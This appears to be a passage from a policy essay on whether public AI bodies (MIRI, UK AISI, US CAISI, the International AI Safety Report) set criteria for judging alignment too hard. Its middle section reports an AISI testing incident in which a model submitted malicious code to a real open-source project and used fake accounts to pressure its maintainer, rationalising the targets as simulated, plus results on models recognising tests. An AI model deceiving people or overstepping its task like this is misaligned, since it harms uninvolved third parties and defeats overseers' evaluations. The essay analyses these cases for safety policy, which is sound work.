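| Threshold | 10^24 operations; an "established consensus" | Numerical for some abilities, absent for misalignment | Agreement among, for example, those four |
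| Judge | A council led by the United States and China | METR, using what the company lets it see | The four people |
| Date | None for lifting the halt | When a company grants access | None |
| Consequence | Development stays halted until it is safe | A report | He stops working on alignment |

All three are more exact about abilities, computing power or timing than about alignment, as is Anthropic's policy. MIRI and Shlegeris had no product to protect, so their vagueness about alignment is the best evidence in these cases that ignorance is a real cause. The answers are also slight evidence against internal disagreement as the main cause, since individuals who could speak for themselves didn't give precise, conflicting thresholds for alignment.

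But Shlegeris did name judges, and he chose them well. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Amodei runs a company that is trying to build it, so if they agreed that alignment was solved, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to either one's interests or temperament. A company could appoint a similarly divided panel to decide whether alignment was proving too hard, without first discovering anything new about alignment.

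## Government institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before public release. They are publicly funded and have no product to sell, so commercial interest should not stop them from saying what evidence would show that alignment is too hard. But they face other constraints, because the companies own the models and the institutes answer to politicians who want AI to make their countries richer.

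### How Britain's institute gets its evidence

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, and promises to make its work available to the world. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. They presented the change as part of their plan for economic growth.

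AISI continued its work on misaligned AI, though its new name suggested a retreat from that concern. It lists alignment among its research areas, along with control, which means overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned. In November 2025 it published alignment evaluations of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects.

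AISI is not a regulator and cannot force a company to hand over a model. Companies voluntarily give it early access and a privileged view of how they develop their systems. It has £66 million a year, so no company can cut off its funding, but a company that felt badly treated could stop cooperating, as METR's partners could. Some of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chair is a technology investor. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

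### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise: to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5.

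In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. AISI was partly at fault, because it had misconfigured the exercise so that there was no apparent solution and had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

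Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether this was an honest mistake. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation.

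After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately whether an attack would harm a real person. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers have such files too. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks. They could not test that properly because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model, although the two organisations worked closely on the investigation.

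The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' alignment had improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

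In their conclusions, Järviniemi and colleagues don't judge how hard alignment is or name a rate of attacks that would show it was failing, though they could easily have picked one. If AISI had said that an attack rate above 1% in these scenarios meant alignment training had failed, Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed, because it attempted no attacks in 300 runs. But even if the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of producing no attacks in 300, and Opus 5.5 may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Developers who trained against such a threshold might end up with models that are better at spotting tests, which is a respectable scientific reason for leaving the number out.

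The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as an important sign of misalignment even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Any future criterion for deciding that alignment is too hard would need a similar rule, because a developer whose model failed could otherwise reply that the model knew no real people were involved. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra concluded that its tools were returning fabricated results, so developers could often use this excuse.

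### A warning to the prime minister

A month later, AISI's directors went further than its researchers. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion that, if things continued as they were, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the directors remained "highly uncertain". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

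This is the closest any of these public bodies has come to officially judging that alignment may be too hard on the present course, though it is not much gloomier than what OpenAI's chief scientist had already published. The quoted passages don't specify what test result would justify changing "could" to "will" or what result would reassure the directors.

The response to the letter is evidence that governments do not always ignore such warnings. Burnham had it published on 30 November and read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Karnofsky had expected a company in the grey zone to struggle to convince governments, but officials who admitted to being in it convinced a prime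 minister, perhaps because they had no product to sell.

But Burnham responded with diplomacy and standards, which are much less disruptive than a halt. The new committee is also meant to unlock AI's opportunities. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published that July, describes the reorganised centre of government as an engine room for economic growth. Ministers with that aim can welcome a general warning more easily than a threshold that might oblige them to act against an industry they are courting.

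An official warning could also move markets. If AISI announced that alignment was failing, and investors became one percentage point more likely to expect a forced halt that halved Anthropic's value, the company's value would fall by about $7 billion at its offer price (1% × 50% × $1.4 trillion). Officials might hesitate to cause such a loss on uncertain evidence, particularly if the company had shared that evidence in confidence. The November letter is a poor test of this because it appeared about an hour after trading opened in New York, when Anthropic's shares had already risen on news of its own delay.

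Inflation figures can also upset markets, so statistics offices announce publication dates long in advance. AISI could likewise publish an alignment threshold and a fixed schedule of reviews. Investors would then know when to expect news and what would count as bad news, so the fear of upsetting markets supports a precise condition more than a vague one.

### America's centre and its secret framework

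The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and gave it a new mandate. CAISI became the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI and help guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad, but judging whether alignment was working was not a central part of its job.

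It nevertheless has extensive access to developers' models. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to fit its new instructions. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST (2026) explained that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

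The public sees much less. In May CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites. The next month, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out President Trump's new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Nobody has reported that an awkward finding prompted the pause, but anyone running a government institute can see from it how quickly politicians can stop them from publishing.

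The executive order required a framework for voluntary testing before release. On 4 August officials previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). At that stage it exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. The officials said they would not publish the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Some in the industry worried that companies not at the preview would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

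As a result, outsiders cannot tell how much of the framework CAISI runs. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that secret testing goes against the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as licensing.

There are decent reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen, and attackers could learn which abilities the government finds most worrying. Neither risk is a reason to hide who makes the decision or what happens to a model that fails. The framework may contain a clear rule about misaligned models, but if only officials and a few companies have read it, the public can't know whether a model has broken the rule or whether the government has ignored a violation.

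Britain's AISI published detailed evidence of misalignment but has no power to stop a model's release. In the United States, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, showed in June that it could use export controls to force a company to withdraw models, but the public can't read the standards the government now uses to review them.

### Wording that a hundred experts can accept

Disagreement among experts probably matters more in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also sits on AISI's advisory board, led more than 100 experts in writing it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. The authors had the final say, so governments could not veto sentences the way they can in the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers. But the authors still needed wording that experts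 with very different views could sign.

On the hardest question, how likely people are to lose control of AI, the International AI Safety Report sets out the range of expert opinion without endorsing any one estimate. It also makes no policy recommendations, so it does not cover what should be done if alignment proves too hard. This vagueness is fairly honest, since readers can see that experts disagree and roughly why. Such disagreement would be much harder to detect in a company's policy, where one sentence has to represent everyone's view.

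Bengio and his co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk relying on weak evidence if they act early and being too late if they wait. A pessimism condition is one way to ease this dilemma. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today could still agree on which future result would change their minds, and might find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will be proved wrong.

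### The public bodies and the five parts

| Part | AISI's report on Mythos 5 | AISI's letter, as quoted | US testing framework | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | How often models attack outsiders, and how they justify it | Capabilities compared with people's ability to control them | Not public | Published research of many kinds |
| Threshold | None | None | Not public | None |
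| Judge | AISI | AISI's directors, advising ministers | Government officials, in an undisclosed arrangement | The authors, who report their disagreements |
| Date | None | None | Before release; details not public | New editions, but no date for a verdict |
| Consequence | Advice to people who test models | Left to ministers | Not public | None |

None of these bodies has publicly said exactly what evidence would show that alignment is too hard. AISI's case suggests more strongly than METR's did that the threshold is missing because evaluators don't know where to set it. AISI has public funding and unusual access, and its researchers explained in detail why their best measurements are hard to interpret. This evidence is somewhat weaker because AISI depends on the companies and may not want to offend them. However, it published very unflattering results about Anthropic's model, so it doesn't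 seem to avoid offence at all costs.

AISI does not say what would follow from a failed test because British ministers make the decisions and officials only advise them. It would overstep its role if it announced that a failure would halt an industry, but it could still announce what it would tell ministers. Britain already does something similar with terrorism. Intelligence analysts set the national threat level independently of ministers, using five published grades, and "severe" means that an attack is highly likely. The analysts keep their evidence secret and attach no number to the grade, but the public can see who set the level and when it last changed.

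AISI could grade the state of alignment in much the same way. The government has said the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. That would be an early opportunity for the institute to name a judge and a review date, even if it has to leave the threshold unspecified.
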